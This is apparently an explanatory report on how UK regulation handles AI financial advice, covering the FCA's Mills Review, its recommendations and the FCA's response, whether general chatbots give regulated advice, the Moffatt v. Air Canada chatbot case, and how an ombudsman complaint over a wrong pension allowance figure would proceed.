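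Mills (2026) commissioned a larger survey for *The Mills Review*, in which the research company Yonder asked 5,026 UK adults of all ages about AI and money. About 26% trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. When given a case in which someone took investment advice from such a tool, only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to recourse.

The answers also suggest that people can find a chatbot useful without believing it is reliable. Among people who use AI, 71% trusted it to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Mills classes 26% of adults as uncritical of AI. Most of them are confident users, but 7% of adults have little confidence in their ability to use AI and still tend to trust its answers.

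False information can also keep influencing people's decisions after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Debt advisers told the Review that they had to guide some clients back to a safer course of action after those clients had received incorrect information from a general chatbot. For the pension client, a prompt correction might therefore need to explain why £34,000 was wrong as well as give the right figure.

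### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* on 6 July 2026. The Review drew on 140 written submissions and describes a consultation in January and February, focus groups, the Yonder survey and a comparison with other countries.

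Mills concludes that the existing framework "remains sound" because it sets out the results firms must achieve rather than the technology they may use. But this conclusion depends on how much people leave to the AI. The Review describes five roles a person can have, shown here with the pension example.

| Person's role | What the AI does in the pension case | How well the Consumer Duty works, according to Mills |
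|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looks up the allowance when she asks | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Works through her contributions with her | Effectively |
| Consultant | Recommends how much to pay in | Effectively, with some questions about suitability and fair value |
| Approver | Prepares the payment for her to authorise | Consent and understanding become harder to prove |
| Observer | Pays money in whenever she has spare cash | Good outcomes may be difficult to prove |

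In the last case, she might have agreed to the arrangement in January and decided in March to buy a flat. Her January consent would then be weak evidence that she wanted the April payment. The Senior Managers Regime becomes harder to apply at about the same point, because it is harder to identify who could have prevented a particular decision.

No firm that responded to the Review argued for a different system of personal accountability, but firms wanted clearer guidance on the reasonable steps they should take. Their agreement is useful evidence that they can work with the current rules, although stricter rules would cost them money, which gave them a reason not to ask for any. Most of the regulated firms that responded objected to competition from AI tools outside the rules, but in that case tighter regulation would fall on their rivals.

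The consumer survey measured people's attitudes and their reactions to imagined services, so it can't show how many people have lost money by following a chatbot's advice. It therefore supports the Review's call to investigate the use of general chatbots better than it would support a decision to regulate them.

Mills makes seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that don't.
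2. Coordinate better with other regulators in the UK and abroad.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI and clarify how existing rules apply.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which works with firms on new uses of AI.
5. Develop ways to establish an agent's identity, its authority to act and who is liable for its actions.
6. Use AI to supervise firms and to detect problems that affect many of them at once.
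7. Develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

The first, the perimeter review, matters most to the friend who used a chatbot. Mills wanted the FCA to complete it within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use general chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the existing legal tests apply to those conversations. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave it unchanged. In the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers over technology companies outside the perimeter.

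The third recommendation would have the FCA make sure that firms can demonstrate how they control their AI systems and that they keep testing them after launch. Mills names hallucinations among the faults that a single check before launch may not address well. The sixth recommendation responds to a weakness in supervising firms one at a time, a weakness that Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) also emphasise in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. If 50 firms use the same model and it makes the same mistake about employer contributions, each firm may see only a few complaints.

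### The FCA's response

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work and plans to test how firms use AI.

Rusu asked the providers of general chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. The FCA set no deadline. A good disclaimer could correct users' mistaken belief that the answers are regulated, but it would not make the answers more accurate or give users anywhere to complain. It might also help the provider defend against a negligence claim.

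She also said that major incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near misses. An adviser who stops a wrong allowance figure before it reaches a client would normally have no complaint to record. If the same fault could have affected thousands of clients, a report of the near miss might help other firms find the fault in their own systems.

On the same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from its supervision, its contact with firms and its AI Lab, which includes the AI Live Testing scheme. The examples cover testing results for different groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for service disruptions. They add no new requirements but are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains. Firms also remain responsible for AI they buy from suppliers,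 so an advice firm can't send its client to the company that made the model.

In its press release on the Review's publication in July, the FCA credited the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime with helping it keep pace with the technology. The FCA already lets firms work with it to test their AI. These tests would be more informative if they also checked whether the firm could use its log to explain a wrong answer.

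The FCA has since addressed agentic AI directly, warning in a statement on 24 November that firms using it should communicate transparently with customers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*).

Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out campaigning for a change in the law despite the risks. This seems to set aside, at least for now, the stronger powers that Mills suggested for the longer term.

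### Whether general chatbots already give regulated advice

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under it. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu said the regulator's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

Gareth Fatchett, a lawyer at FS Legal Solicitors, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's conclusion that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". If chatbots already give regulated advice, the FCA could act without a wider remit, because carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence. Fatchett accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

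The FCA's test of what a customer could reasonably have understood gives some support to the view that general chatbots can give financial advice. A user who tells a chatbot her age, savings and goals and gets back the name of a fund could easily take that as advice. The legal definition of advice is also wider for unauthorised businesses than for most authorised firms. For unauthorised businesses, it can cover an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if the opinion is not tailored to the person. Mills accepts that chatbots may give recommendations that are more personal than those authorised firms can offer through targeted support.

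But a business needs authorisation only if it carries on a regulated activity "by way of business". A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can argue that investment advice is not its business. It can also point to its disclaimers, which affect how a user can reasonably understand the chatbot's answers. This defence would be weaker if the company were paid to recommend particular financial products, and Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to blur the boundary.

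Fatchett's side therefore seems to have a stronger case when a chatbot recommends a named fund than when it explains how pensions work. The £34,000 answer would probably not be regulated advice on either view, because it states a figure and expresses no opinion on an investment. A ruling that chatbots give regulated advice would not automatically help someone who had bought a bad fund, because the ombudsman generally deals with authorised firms and still could not consider a complaint about a provider that broke the law by operating without authorisation.

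### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A 2024 Canadian case shows how an ordinary customer can prove what a company's chatbot said. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within that period.

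Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule, so anyone who followed the link could have discovered the contradiction. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, and an Air Canada employee later admitted in an email that the chatbot had used misleading words.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

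Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The decision does not bind British courts or the ombudsman, and the dispute did not concern investment advice. The case is most similar to one involving an advice firm's app, because Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to serve its own customers. It is a much weaker guide to whether the maker of a general chatbot owes a duty to everyone who asks it about money.

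### What a complaint turns on

If the pension client complains, her firm normally has eight weeks to reply before she can go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking account of the law, the FCA's rules and good industry practice. If the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, the ombudsman decides what most probably happened. The final decision binds the firm if she accepts it.

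Her complaint would first depend on the words she saw. A screenshot of "You can pay in another £34,000" would be strong evidence, and the firm's log could confirm it or show that the next message corrected the figure. Without a screenshot or a log, her account and her actions may be the best evidence. A payment of exactly £34,000 an hour after the conversation would support her account.

She would also need to show that the answer led her to make the payment. The firm might reply that she knew about her employer's contributions. But its database held them too, and a client who asks for her remaining allowance could reasonably expect the app to account for them. The firm would have a better defence if she had arranged to pay in £34,000 before she asked.

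The compensation may be less than the £4,800 bill. The ombudsman usually tries to put clients back in the position they would have been in without the mistake, and this client will normally have had tax relief on the £12,000 she overpaid. Her remaining loss would include having that money locked in a pension and paying tax when she withdraws it.

A complaint about unsuitable advice needs different evidence, because a log proving every figure correct would not settle it. If the agent correctly gave her allowance as £22,000 and then suggested that she pay it all in, the dispute would be about her plan to buy a flat. The ombudsman would ask whether the firm had recorded the plan, whether it should have asked about it, and whether the agent's words amounted to a recommendation.

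A client may also find it hard to tell whom to complain to. Mills notes that some financial firms have put their own apps inside ChatGPT. If the firm's app returns £22,000 and the chatbot then tells the client £34,000, the error may have come from a company outside the FCA's remit. The firm would need a record of exactly what its app sent, and the client would need a record of the conversation.

Mills found that AI helps some people write clearer complaints, but that others now send firms and the ombudsman irrelevant legal arguments written by chatbots. In future, a client's agent might settle a simple complaint directly with the firm's agent. Both agents would need reliable records, and a person would still have to take over complex or sensitive cases.

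Finally, an error may not be discovered for a long time. The client may not learn of the tax charge until she completes her 2026-27 return, which is due by 31 January 2028. She can generally complain within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when she should have realised she had cause to complain. For an answer given on 10 December 2026, the six years end in December 2032. If the firm deleted its advice records after the five-year minimum, she could still complain for at least another year, and the firm would have no records to show the ombudsman.
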